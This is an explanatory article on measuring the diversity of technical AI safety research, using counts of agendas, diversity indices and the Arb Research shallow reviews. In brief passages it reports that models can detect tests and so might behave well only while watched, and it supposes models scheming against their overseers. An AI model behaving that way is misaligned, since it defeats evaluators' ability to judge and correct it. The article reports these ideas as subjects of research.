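# How diverse is technical AI safety research? Counts of agendas, researchers and papers over time

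## What is a technical AI safety agenda, and why count them?

Technical AI safety is research into how to build, test and supervise artificial intelligence systems so that they do not accidentally cause serious harm. Much of it is called alignment, the effort to make these systems act according to human values or intentions. Modern work on alignment grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000. Most academics dismissed this work as fringe until quite recently, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 essay in the online AI publication Transformer. Companies and non-profits now do a growing share of the research, with money and computers that universities struggle to match.

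Counting the work in a field requires first defining what the field includes. One of the fullest counts is a series of yearly lists that Gavin Leech and co-authors began in 2023. They call the lists "shallow reviews", partly because they spend only a couple of hours on each entry. The third in the series, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers technical work that aims to keep future AI systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". This includes research on restraining dangerous capabilities, getting systems to follow instructions, giving them good values, containing systems whose values may be bad, and finding out how large the danger is.

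Single words in the definition account for much of what it leaves out. "Technical" excludes policy, strategy, legislation and standards. "Unintended" excludes misuse, the harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. "Future" excludes most work on fairness and bias in systems already on the market, although Arb Research does not name fairness among its exclusions. Some work on these topics is still counted. Tests of whether models know dangerous biology have their own entry, though misuse is a large part of the worry there, and a paper by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks on making language models fairer is included because they used a safety technique.

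Others define the field differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list, includes the downstream impact of AI systems and the security of the infrastructure used to test them. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) treats bias, misinformation and inequality as the concerns of a separate ideal of alignment, and cites a 2025 analysis by Roytburg and Miller which found that safety researchers and AI ethics researchers each tend to cite their own side. Some critics think the technical core is too narrow. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that alignment research has neglected questions such as who sets the objectives and who answers for the results. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026)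 complained of a bias towards technical methods and metrics, at the expense of qualitative research on people. A narrow definition tends to make the field look more uniform than a broad one, so two counts are comparable only if they use the same definition.

### What makes an agenda

Within technical AI safety, the usual unit of counting is the research agenda, a line of work that spans several papers and often several organisations. Its contributors share a method, an aim or a group of colleagues. Arb Research lists about 70 agendas, but acknowledges that one paper or researcher can belong to several. It also says that some agendas are much closer to a single coherent project than others.

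The work on circuits at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a coherent agenda, because a newcomer can find out who leads it, what it is for and what comes next. A language model is a neural network that learns from training, so no programmer writes down the procedure it follows. Researchers on circuits try to recover that procedure. They break the network into interacting components, describe what a group of components (a "circuit") computes, then test that description by intervening on the components and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Chris Olah's interpretability team has pursued this for years with a shared vocabulary and tools. In 2025 Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing circuits and a long study that applied it to a language model, and the tools became open source.

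Arb Research's other example is what it calls "iterative alignment": nudging a model towards good behaviour by optimising its output. After a company trains a base model to predict text, a post-training team adjusts it. In one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers and the team rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on this across most of the large AI companies, counting part-timers as fractions of a full-time worker. The review describes the agenda as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". Nobody has published a founding statement of why this work should be enough, so the reviewers supply the reasoning themselves as a set of assumptions: that progress is fairly smooth, that models will not manage to deceive people at the first attempt, and that they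 will learn roughly human concepts.

Iterative alignment may not be an agenda. Gavin Leech (2023), in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, listed much the same work under the older name of prosaic alignment and remarked that it was "not really an agenda", only a part of other agendas. Circuits is a research programme in the ordinary sense, while iterative alignment is closer to a description of people's jobs, yet each takes up about one line in a list. The number of agendas is therefore a crude measure of diversity.

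### The main families of work

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and optimisation are. Its researchers want results that hold for advanced AI of any design. For example, they ask under what conditions a system that can rewrite itself will keep its goals from one version to the next.

Prosaic alignment instead builds on Paul Christiano's argument in the 2010s that people might well build human-level AI without any fundamentally new idea about the nature of intelligence. If so, safety researchers can start on today's machine-learning methods. Christiano had himself written papers on agent foundations, and *What just happened?*, by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, traces this history in detail. One current question in prosaic alignment is whether "inoculation prompting" works. A model that picks up a mild bad habit in training may become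 more inclined to behave badly in general, so researchers have tried explicitly asking for the mild misbehaviour during training, in the hope that the model won't carry it over into ordinary use.

Interpretability, which includes the circuits work, studies the internal computations of a trained model. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, for example, found that a language model uses trigonometry to add two numbers. Evaluations, or evals, test what a model can do or tends to do, and include attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that large language models can often detect when they are being tested. This affects how all other evaluations are interpreted, because a model could behave well only during tests.

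Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. Three proposals were being discussed around 2018: Christiano's iterated amplification, Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling and Geoffrey Irving's debate. In a debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The idea is that it is easier to argue convincingly for a true claim than for a false one. Researchers want to know whether that still holds when the debaters are much cleverer than the judge.

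Most of this research considers one AI system at a time. Multi-agent work studies how many systems interact with each other and with people. A typical question is whether language models that compete for an audience drift into bad behaviour that none of them showed before. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, thinks much of the harm will come from these interactions, because a society of humans and machines can go wrong through feedback loops even if every machine in it passes inspection. This view has some support nearer the mainstream. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak's blog, reports real progress on aligning single models and calls for extending the work to vast numbers of agents.

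The families overlap because their names refer to different kinds of things. "Agent foundations" and "prosaic alignment" reflect different views of what advanced AI will be like, "interpretability" and "evaluations" describe what a researcher examines, and "scalable oversight" names a problem. Someone who reads a language model's internals to catch it cheating on a safety test is doing prosaic alignment, interpretability and evaluations at once. Reviewers choose where to count such a project partly by taste, and their choices change the totals.

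### Monoculture or pre-paradigmatic?

Critics have said both that the field has too few ideas and that it has too many. A late 2025 essay in Transformer made the first complaint, arguing that a small, homogeneous community does much of the work, and so "research coalesces around a few small clusters, rather than spreading bets widely". According to the essay, researchers and funders live and work close together in a handful of cities, and a small group of like-minded donors pays for much of the training of newcomers, so people may mistake groupthink for truth. Its main example is the rush into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer models, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called "misguided" and blamed on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them.

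This evidence is testimony and anecdote rather than a count of research, but some of it comes from people in the field. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with experts, "being too insular" and "not enough independent thought" were among the most common answers to a question about the movement's mistakes. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and does not claim that they represent the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the phrase "epistemic monoculture risks", which comes from a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues. A monoculture is a field in which nearly everyone shares the same methods and assumptions. The danger, as the forum post *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* explains, is that people who have all read the same few authors are likely to make the same mistake.

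The opposite complaint is that the field is "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by the agent foundations group Dovetail, explains it as the lack of any generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Leech wrote in 2023 that people had warned him of this when he entered the field, and that they were right, since in five years "the live agendas have changed completely". Without an agreed method, people may not even agree about which agendas could succeed in principle. *Disagreements about alignment* proposes addressing this through deliberate work on each agenda's foundations. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes a divide between researchers who study what models do and researchers who study how models represent things, and asks for common conferences and terminology.

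Jha and colleagues go further and argue that some of the programmes work against each other. They distinguish three things that people mean by an aligned system: that it reliably does what its developers want, that it does not worsen social ills, and that it does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. For example, reducing a model's tendency to make things up is a gain for anyone worried about misinformation. Someone worried about an AI takeover may object, because the same change could make the model more competent and more aware of its situation, and so better at scheming against its overseers. Jha and colleagues show that such a conflict is possible, but leave the question of how often it occurs in practice to future experiments. They also grant that some projects, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, serve several of these ideals together.

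The two complaints can both be true of the same field. A monoculture is mainly a matter of shared assumptions and backgrounds, and people who share those could still easily lack settled methods and disagree about what to work on, as in a pre-paradigmatic field. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* makes both complaints about AI safety. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI replied that he had entered the field despite disliking MIRI's approach, and doubted that "monoculture" was the right word. A long list of agendas also doesn't mean that the field has covered its options. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by the company AE Studio, reports that the alignment researchers surveyed generally did not think existing agendas covered the space of plausible approaches well.

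### What a count can settle

Leech originally compiled a list because nobody can improve how a field uses its people and money without knowing how it uses them now, and there was no common knowledge in alignment of which projects were active, which had ended and which had only changed their names. The same list helps with the dispute because it can show how many lines of work are active, roughly how many people work on each, and how fast the mix changes. If nearly everyone worked on two or three agendas, it would be hard to argue that the field was split among many rival programmes.

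A headcount does not show why people work where they do. Mechanistic interpretability may have grown because researchers judged it promising. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who have watched the influx, gave other reasons in 2024, quoted in Transformer: students need advisors, funders need people to give grants to, and "there is free pizza". A headcount also does not show whether two agendas with different names rest on the same mistaken premise.

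A count also doesn't measure the quality of the work. Sparse coding, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features that a person can understand, has 44 publications in Arb Research's 2025 list, more than any other agenda except attacks on current models. In one of that year's publications, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from trying sparse coding on practical tasks and said it had decided to give the technique lower priority.

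## How can the diversity of a research field be measured?

A list of 70 research agendas could describe a field in which 70 teams of similar size pursue unrelated ideas, or one in which nearly everyone works on two agendas and a handful of people work on the other 68. Ecologists faced this problem first, because a forest can contain dozens of tree species and still be almost all pine. Much of the mathematics of diversity comes from ecology, and it applies to research if agendas are treated as species and researchers or papers as individual plants or animals.

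### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling argued in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007) that diversity means some mixture of the same three properties in ecology, finance, energy policy and many other subjects. Variety is the number of categories. Balance is how evenly the people, papers or animals are spread across those categories. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. An increase in any of these makes a system more diverse, other things being equal, but none is enough alone.

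Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of insect, reptile and mammal species. Disparity alone can also mislead. A country's energy supply may reasonably count as less diverse if 90% of it comes from one of three very different sources than if it comes equally from three more similar ones.

Disparity also matters before any counting starts, because someone has to decide whether two things are different enough to count separately. Stirling gives the example of renewable energy, which can be counted as one category or split into wind, solar, hydro, tidal and biomass. Prosaic alignment can be counted as one category or split into several in the same way.

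Diversity protects against ignorance and groupthink, but spreading resources more widely means giving some of them to options that currently look worse, so a high diversity score is not automatically good. There is also no single agreed way to compute the score. *Do synthesis centers synthesize?* used seven different measures to assess the variety, evenness and disparity of topics in scientific publications. *The mosaic of science*, a study of research groups in Colombia, reports that there is still no consensus on definitions.

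### From shares to an effective number

Most measures of balance start from shares. Write p(i) for the share of a field's researchers who work on agenda i, so that all the shares add up to 1. The best-known measure is Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory:

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ adds up the expression over all agendas. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, interprets 1/p(i) as a measure of rarity, since it is large for a rare agenda and small for a common one. H is then the average of the logarithm of rarity over everyone in the field. If everyone works on one agenda, H is 0. If n agendas are equal in size, H is ln n, the highest value possible for n agendas.

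Entropy, however, is a poor scale for arguments about diversity. In an imaginary court case that Leinster adapts from Lou Jost, an oil company plans to destroy all wildlife on half of a group of 16 islands. Each island has the equivalent of four equally common species, and no species lives on more than one island, so the group has the equivalent of 64 species before the destruction and 32 after it. Entropy falls from ln 64 to ln 32, which is 83% of the original, so the company can claim that 83% of the diversity will survive. Its opponents can claim, with equally correct arithmetic, that 83% will be lost, because the islands to be destroyed also have an entropy of ln 32.

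Raising e (about 2.718) to the power H fixes this by undoing the logarithm. The result, exp(H), falls by half in this case, from 64 to 32. Ecologists call it the effective number of species. For a research field, it is the effective number of agendas, which is the number of equally sized agendas that would give the same H as the unequal ones observed.

A second route to an effective number goes through the concentration index:

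Σ p(i)²

The sum Σ p(i)² is the probability that two researchers picked at random work on the same agenda, if the same person can be picked twice. Economists call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and American regulators use it to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. Its reciprocal, 1/Σ p(i)², is again an effective number, which political scientists use to count the parties in a parliament.

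Two hypothetical fields each have 100 researchers and four agendas, so a plain count of agendas gives the same result for both. In Field A, 25 researchers work on each agenda. In Field B, 70 work on one agenda and 10 on each of the others. Each share in Field A is 0.25, and its square is 0.0625. The four squares add up to 0.25, so the effective number of agendas is 1/0.25, or 4. In Field B the squares are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.52, so the effective number is 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

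Entropy gives a milder verdict on Field B, about 2.6 effective agendas. The two figures differ because the concentration index depends mainly on the largest agendas, while entropy gives more weight to the small ones. Both belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers:

(Σ p(i)^q)^(1/(1−q))

The number q sets how much weight common categories get. At q = 0, the formula counts the agendas. At q = 1, it would divide by zero, but it approaches exp(H) as q approaches 1. At q = 2, it is 1/Σ p(i)², and as q grows without limit, it approaches 1 divided by the largest share. The table adds a Field C, which has three agendas of equal size.

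| | Plain count (q = 0) | exp(H) (q = 1) | 1/Σ p(i)² (q = 2) | 1/largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A: 25/25/25/25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Field B: 70/10/10/10 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Field C: three equal agendas | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Field B scores higher than Field C on the plain count and lower on every other measure. Leinster holds that no single value of q is right, because the choice depends on whether one cares about rare types for their own sake. The plain count is relevant to someone who wants at least one team on every promising idea, while the last columns matter more to someone who fears that one shared mistake could mislead most of the field. The columns can differ greatly. For example, there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so in effect there is barely more than one species.

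### Adding the distance between agendas

All the Hill numbers rest on the assumption that any two agendas are completely different. Ten species of larch count for as much as ten unrelated kinds of tree. To drop this assumption one needs a distance d(i,j) for each pair of agendas, running from 0 for two agendas that are really the same to 1 for two that have nothing in common. The usual measure is then Rao–Stirling diversity:

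Σ d(i,j) p(i) p(j)

The sum runs over all pairs of different agendas. The statistician C. R. Rao introduced the formula, and Stirling proposed it for science and technology. *Phylogeny-based metrics of biodiversity* (2026) explains it, using animals, as the expected difference between two individuals drawn at random. Eguchi (2026) shows in *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* that the formula reduces to 1 − Σ p(i)² when every distance is 1.

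Now suppose the four agendas in Field A are close variants of one another, with a distance of 0.2 between any two, while those in Field B are entirely different, with a distance of 1. Each pair in Field A contributes 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0125. Counting each pair in both orders gives 12 pairs and a total of 0.15. Under the same counting, the large agenda in Field B forms six pairs with the small ones, each contributing 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. The small agendas form six pairs among themselves, each contributing 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The total is 0.42 + 0.06, or 0.48.

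Field A was about twice as diverse as Field B by the concentration index, but it now has less than a third of Field B's score. (Stirling's version counts each pair once, which halves the scores to 0.075 and 0.24 but doesn't change their order.) Leinster converts the original scores back into effective numbers by taking the reciprocal of 1 minus the score. Field A then has the equivalent of about 1.2 completely different agendas, and Field B still has 1.9.

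Such reversals also happen with real data. Leinster describes a count of butterflies in the canopy and understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. When the calculation treated all species as equally different, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey for every value of q. But most of the canopy butterflies belonged to three species of a single genus. When the calculation treated species of the same genus as half alike, the understorey was more diverse for most values of q.

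Stirling offers a more general formula that lets users choose how much the distances matter. It raises d(i,j) to a power α and the product p(i) p(j) to a power β. Setting both powers to 1 gives the ordinary measure, and setting both to 0 just counts the pairs. In the invented example, lowering α from 1 to 0.25 while keeping β at 1 raises Field A's score to about 0.50, which makes it the higher score again. Field A would also score higher with α at 1 if its agendas were more than 0.64 apart. Stirling does not think there can be one definitive index, and recommends varying such settings openly to see which conclusions still hold.

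The economist Martin Weitzman had earlier proposed a measure that uses distances alone. Agendas are removed from the list one at a time until only one is left, and each agenda's distance from its nearest remaining neighbour is recorded as it is removed. The score is the sum of these distances, using the order of removal that makes the sum largest. Field A scores 0.6 (three distances of 0.2), and Field B scores 3. Field B would still score 3 if 97 of its 100 researchers worked on the main agenda and one worked on each of the others. For that reason, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, suggest reading Weitzman's measure as an indicator of which classes a population contains, regardless of their importance in it.

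A single number that mixes variety, balance and disparity can also hide what has changed. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, followed American industries from 1850 onwards, comparing them by the occupations they employed. The number of industries hardly changed, but the effective number rose from around 10 to around 80 by 1960 as workers spread more evenly across them. However, the industries' occupations became so similar that, after discounting the overlap, diversity fell from the equivalent of about 10 separate industries in 1850 to about four in 2000. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, likewise objects that Rao–Stirling diversity leaves the combination of variety and balance unresolved, and prefers to measure each of the three properties separately on a scale from 0 to 1.

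van Dam raises a further difficulty that bears directly on worries about monoculture. Take three agendas that each rest on three assumptions, with any two agendas sharing exactly one. All three might share the same assumption, or each pair might share a different one. The distances between pairs are identical in the two cases, so Rao–Stirling diversity is identical too. But in the first case one false assumption would undermine all three agendas, and in the second it would undermine at most two. van Dam's own measure does separate the cases, but it gives the higher score to the first, because the three agendas then draw on seven assumptions in total instead of six. Someone who mainly fears a common error would rank them the other way round.

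### How the numbers can mislead

The simplest way to change a diversity score is to redraw the categories. If a reviewer splits the large agenda in Field B into seven agendas of 10 people each, the field has ten equal agendas and its effective number rises from 1.9 to 10, even though nobody has changed jobs. Merging all of Field A's agendas into one cuts its effective number from 4 to 1. Lists of safety agendas can be distorted in the same way, since iterative alignment and circuits each take up one line.

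Including the distances between agendas limits how much reclassification can inflate the diversity score. Suppose the seven new agendas in Field B are only 0.1 apart from each other and still at a distance of 1 from the rest. The Rao–Stirling score then rises from 0.48 to 0.52, and the equivalent number of completely different agendas from 1.9 to 2.1. Leinster gives the example of a species that biologists reclassify as two. Diversity can double by one measure if the calculation treats the two new species as having nothing in common, but it barely changes if they are treated as 90% alike. Leaving distances out is therefore also a choice, because it assumes that all agendas are completely different, and it can only raise the estimate.

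Measured diversity also depends on how one counts work that fits no agenda. Imagine a field with three agendas of 20 people each and another 40 people under "miscellaneous". If one treats the miscellaneous class as a single agenda, 1/Σ p(i)² is 3.6. If the 40 people are pursuing 40 separate projects, it is 8.1, and if one leaves them out, it is 3. The entropy-based number changes more between the first two cases, from 3.8 to 16.6, because it gives more weight to small agendas. A miscellaneous class also has no sensible distance from the other agendas, since its members may have nothing in common. When the class is large, a reader can do no better than calculate the result with it as one agenda and again as separate projects, and treat the two answers as limits.

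Shares can also mislead when the whole field is growing. An agenda with 20 researchers in a field of 100 has a share of 20%. If it grows to 30 researchers while the field grows to 600, its share drops to 5% even though the agenda has grown by half. Klinger and colleagues found that the 15 companies most active in AI research took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019 and almost a fifth in early 2020. Their share fell because everyone else was publishing more, not because the companies had cut back.

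Diversity measures of this kind depend only on proportions, so they can miss a field's decline. Leinster notes that if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity does not change. Similarly, a funding crisis that halved the number of researchers on every safety agenda would not change the scores, even if some agendas were down to one person. Absolute numbers should therefore appear alongside the shares.

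Sample size also matters, because a larger sample turns up more rare types. Ten species among 50 animals and 18 species among 100 animals are hard to compare directly. When Klinger and colleagues compared company research with other research, they drew random samples of 1,000 papers from each group and repeated the draw 30 times.

### Getting categories and distances from text

Reviewers can sort a few hundred papers by hand, but they need software for tens of thousands. A common choice is a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It represents each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and each paper as a mixture of topics. One paper might be 60% about reinforcement learning, 30% about robots and 10% about something else. Averaging the mixtures across all papers gives the shares p(i). The distances between topics usually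 come from the same data, with topics counted as closer the more often they appear together in papers.

This replaces a reviewer's one large judgement with many small choices, so it is less objective than it sounds. Klinger and colleagues report their choices in unusual detail. They started with 1.84 million papers from an online archive and counted as AI research everything in four of its subject categories, plus any other papers that used an unusual number of terms typical of those four. Their topic model found 750 topics in the abstracts. They discarded 193 of these, about a quarter, which left 557. The discarded topics either appeared in more than a tenth of the papers, and were mostly stock academic phrases, or consisted of no more than two words.

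They then had to decide when a paper "contains" a topic. In some calculations they set the threshold at a tenth of the paper's mixture, and in others they assigned each paper wholly to its main topic. They also tried several formulas for distance. Their model sets the number of topics automatically, but in latent Dirichlet allocation, an older and more widely used method, the analyst chooses it. A larger number splits the field more finely, so setting it raises the same problem of splitting and merging that a reviewer faces.

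Measuring the distance between ideas by how often they appear together in text can make rival solutions to the same problem look close, simply because researchers keep comparing them in the same abstract. It can also make two communities that share a doubtful premise look far apart, because they use different words and never cite the same examples. Text can show which ideas people write about together, but it is much weaker evidence of whether those ideas would fail together.

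Newer methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from each abstract. Abstracts with similar content get similar lists, and a clustering program groups them. The analyst still chooses the language model, which part of the paper to feed into it, and how similar texts must be to share a cluster. Biologists who study gut bacteria have long done something similar, grouping DNA sequences into artificial species with clustering methods that Leinster calls "sophisticated but somewhat arbitrary".

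Diversity can be measured without sorting papers into categories. One can draw pairs of papers at random, record how similar each pair is, and take the reciprocal of the average similarity. Leinster shows that this estimates the distance-sensitive version of 1/Σ p(i)² without requiring boundaries between agendas. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends similarity-based measures for machine learning for related reasons, because Hill numbers require known shares and ignore similarity. The result then depends on how similarity is measured, and van Dam points out that there are many ways to calculate it from the same data.

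Because no single setting is clearly correct, Klinger and colleagues calculated three versions of each of three diversity measures. They then repeated this with a different definition of AI and a different topic model, choosing the number of topics at random between 200 and 400 in each of 20 runs. The balance and Rao–Stirling measures gave similar results throughout. Weitzman's measure, which does not depend on how many papers each topic has, sometimes rose and levelled off at different times.

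## How do agenda maps and annual reviews count the field?

To calculate an effective number of agendas, someone must first list the agendas and decide what belongs to each. In technical AI safety, individuals and small teams have done most of this work, usually in very long forum posts. Some counted publications, others organisations or agendas, and each left out a different part of the field. The count can therefore rise from one list to the next because the compilers made different choices, as well as because the research changed.

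### Reviews before 2023

A forum writer who goes by Larks published a yearly *Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* from 2016 to 2021. Larks wrote it for donors, who mostly need to know which organisations do good work and could use more money. A review that meets that need may give little information about what share of the field's researchers work on each idea. Gavin Leech contrasted his own 2023 list with Larks's review, explaining that directing donations was not his main aim.

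In 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released a bibliographic database of the field in which each entry is a single publication. Other people can re-sort such a database under their own categories, which is hard to do with a written review. But it can't include work that nobody has written up, and a plain count of entries gives a short note as much weight as the report of a three-year project.

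*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Larsen and Lifland, 2022) covers the field mostly by organisation. Larsen and Lifland wrote it because they knew of no good source on who was doing what. They spent about 75 hours on it, gave their own opinion of each approach, and published it early in the hope that readers would correct them. The entries on the Center for AI Safety and the Center on Long-Term Risk changed after people from those organisations commented.

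Larsen and Lifland's summary table has 24 rows. The first column is headed "Approach", but most rows are organisations or university labs. Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood Research each have a row that includes interpretability. DeepMind has one row for debate, a method for identifying agents, the oversight of a model's written reasoning, and the study of how AI could go wrong. The oversight of written reasoning also has its own row, as roughly one person's summer project. Counting each row as one idea would therefore count interpretability three times and most of DeepMind's work once. Larsen and Lifland also warned that they were unfamiliar with most academic work on alignment and had included only a few academics.

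### The shallow reviews

In 2023, Leech switched to counting agendas. He included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it. This rule allows very small projects, and five of the agendas on the list had an estimated staff of one. The count also depends on what Leech happened to hear about, and he said the list was probably a couple of months behind because he doesn't go to parties. He disclosed that he had worked with some of the groups on it.

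He first planned to cover only alignment, but people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including evaluations and the less ambitious kinds of interpretability. He widened the scope to safety but left out governance, secret work, and research that academics and ordinary labs did not describe as alignment. He expected the post to contain more than ten false claims and invited readers to point them out.

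For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), Leech and his co-authors tried to find research that never appears on the community's forums. They searched conferences and the preprint archive arXiv, collected every post on the Alignment Forum, and reviewed the top 100 posts by readers' votes and by novelty. Their inclusion criterion was "vibes", meaning whether the work seemed relevant to them. They admitted that a lot of the best material had ended up under "Miscellaneous", and took this as a sign that their categories were wrong or that a tree of categories was the wrong structure. One reader noticed that the accompanying spreadsheet listed the Center for AI Safety twice, once under its full name and once under its initials.

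The 2025 edition covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025 and came out in mid-December 2025. No 2026 edition appears to have followed by early December 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded the 2025 edition and also funds many of the agendas it lists. A reader of the 2024 edition had suggested a living document in which researchers could edit their own entries. In the comments on the 2025 edition, a member of the Arb Research team wrote that they were thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual". So far, the review's website, spreadsheet, and public code and data cover only the 2025 edition's twelve months.

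### How Arb Research compiled the 2025 list

Arb Research began by gathering links, according to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website. From arXiv it took every paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" (a rival term that some academics use) in the title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 safety researchers. It added all posts on the Alignment Forum, all posts about AI on the related forum LessWrong, link collections kept by four other people, several conference and workshop pages, and whatever it came across on Twitter during the year.

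Everything the 120 researchers posted to arXiv became a candidate in this search, but papers by outsiders had to contain one of the three phrases or have been noticed by someone in the community. If outsiders tend to have different ideas, the search will make the field look more uniform than it is.

The team drafted its list of agendas from the previous year's edition, its own knowledge and the first papers it found. After collecting about 300 links by hand, it built software to collect the rest, for a total of about 3,300 candidates. A language model then filtered the candidates for relevance and suggested an agenda for each. The team gave the model one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, but the model still systematically left things out. People then re-sorted by hand everything that had passed a cautious version of the filter. A relevant paper that the model had discarded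 could return only if someone on the team already knew about it.

Arb Research collected more than 2,000 links for its review. It says in one place that about 700 of them were included, and in another that the finished review has about 800 links, many of them added by hand. By either count, the team rejected well over half of what it had found. The diversity of the final list depends on those rejections as much as on the search.

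The team divided the roughly 70 agendas among its members, who split or merged many of them as they worked. The number of agendas therefore depends partly on how finely each person preferred to divide their share. The team checked with the people involved in most agendas that seemed to have produced nothing that year. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. Specialists are good at spotting a missing paper in their own area, but are less well placed to notice that the team has counted their area as five agendas and someone else's as one.

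An automatic method might have provided an independent check on these choices. The team tried to get an AI to revise the categories from the bottom up to fit the papers, and also tried automated clustering, but "the results weren't very good". The team doesn't explain what was wrong with them, and is considering more specialised methods based on embeddings. So far, the only evidence for the 2025 categories is that the team and its reviewers found them reasonable.

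The software also introduced errors. A commenter who appears to work at AE Studio, which runs a research programme on "neglected approaches" to alignment, found that the three publications listed under that programme had working links but invented titles. The entry also cited a criticism of the programme that did not exist, with an obvious placeholder as its web address. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible, and did not know how many other entries had the same problem. Arb Research has since corrected the titles and removed the criticism.

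The invented titles did not change the number of publications, because the links led to real work, but other errors do affect the counts. In the list of attacks on current models, which has 57 outputs, an auditing tool called Petri and a study of "agentic misalignment" each appear twice. The list for capability evaluations includes a funder's call for grant applications. One paper on inoculation prompting appears under two agendas, with Nevan Wichers as first author in one and Said Boulite in the other, so anyone counting authors from the review would count one person too many. These errors are not serious in a guide for finding work, which is what the review is meant to be, but they make small differences between agendas too unreliable to interpret.

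### Can the editions be compared?

Arb Research reports about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and explains the rise by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." It also estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. If publications grew at that rate, growth would account for about 60 of the 500 links added between 2024 and 2025, and looking harder would account for the other 440. The time spent on each entry also rose, from about one hour to about two.

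The number of agendas changes less dramatically. The table counts every agenda that has its own description, and has a separate count for the companies, institutes and university labs that the editors listed apart from the agendas because they pursue several lines of work at once.

| Edition | Subject headings, with the number of agendas under each | Agendas | Organisations listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
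| 2023 | Understand existing models (12), Control the thing (13), Make AI solve it (6), Theory (18) | 49 | 6 |
| 2024 | Understand existing models (12), Control the thing (11), Safety by design (1), Make AI solve it (8), Theory (14) | 46 | at least 15 |
| 2025 | Black-box safety (25), White-box safety (14), Safety by construction (3), Make AI solve it (5), Theory (9), Multi-agent first (6), Evals (12) | 74 | 5 |

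The number of agendas fell from 49 in 2023 to 46 in 2024, but the total including the separate organisations rose from 55 to at least 61. Whether variety went up or down that year depends on whether one counts the miscellaneous entries.

The headings cause a similar problem. If each agenda counts as one unit and the concentration index measures how evenly the agendas are spread over the headings, the effective number of headings is 3.6 in 2023, 4.0 in 2024 and 4.9 in 2025. The increase since 2024 depends on a change in the headings. The first two editions put evaluations and interpretability under one heading, "Understand existing models", but in 2025 Arb Research gave evaluations their own heading because there were so many of them. Recombining evaluations with white-box safety, the review's other name for interpretability, lowers the 2025 figure to 3.8.

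The fall in theory from 18 agendas to 9 also partly reflects changes in how agendas were classified. Proposals to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe counted as theory in 2023 and as "Safety by construction" in 2025. Game theory for AI systems moved from theory to the new multi-agent heading.

The main division has changed too. The earlier editions separated understanding a model from controlling it, while the 2025 edition separates black-box work on a model's behaviour from white-box work on its internals. Steering a model by changing its internal activity used to count as control and now counts as interpretability, although the work is the same. Leech also placed each piece of work under only one heading, whereas the 2025 edition allows a person or a paper to appear in several places. For example, a 2025 study of how language models pass on hidden traits through their training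 data appears under three agendas.

The kind of agenda listed has also changed. Arb Research describes the 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". In 2023, 17 of the 49 agendas were named after an organisation, a team or a person, such as "Redwood: control evaluations" or "Levoso Algorithm Interpretability". None of the 74 agendas in 2025 is. An agenda named after a team tends to disappear from the list when the team breaks up, while one named after a method stays as long as anyone uses the method. The older editions will therefore tend to show more agendas appearing and disappearing, even if researchers were changing their minds no faster than in later years.

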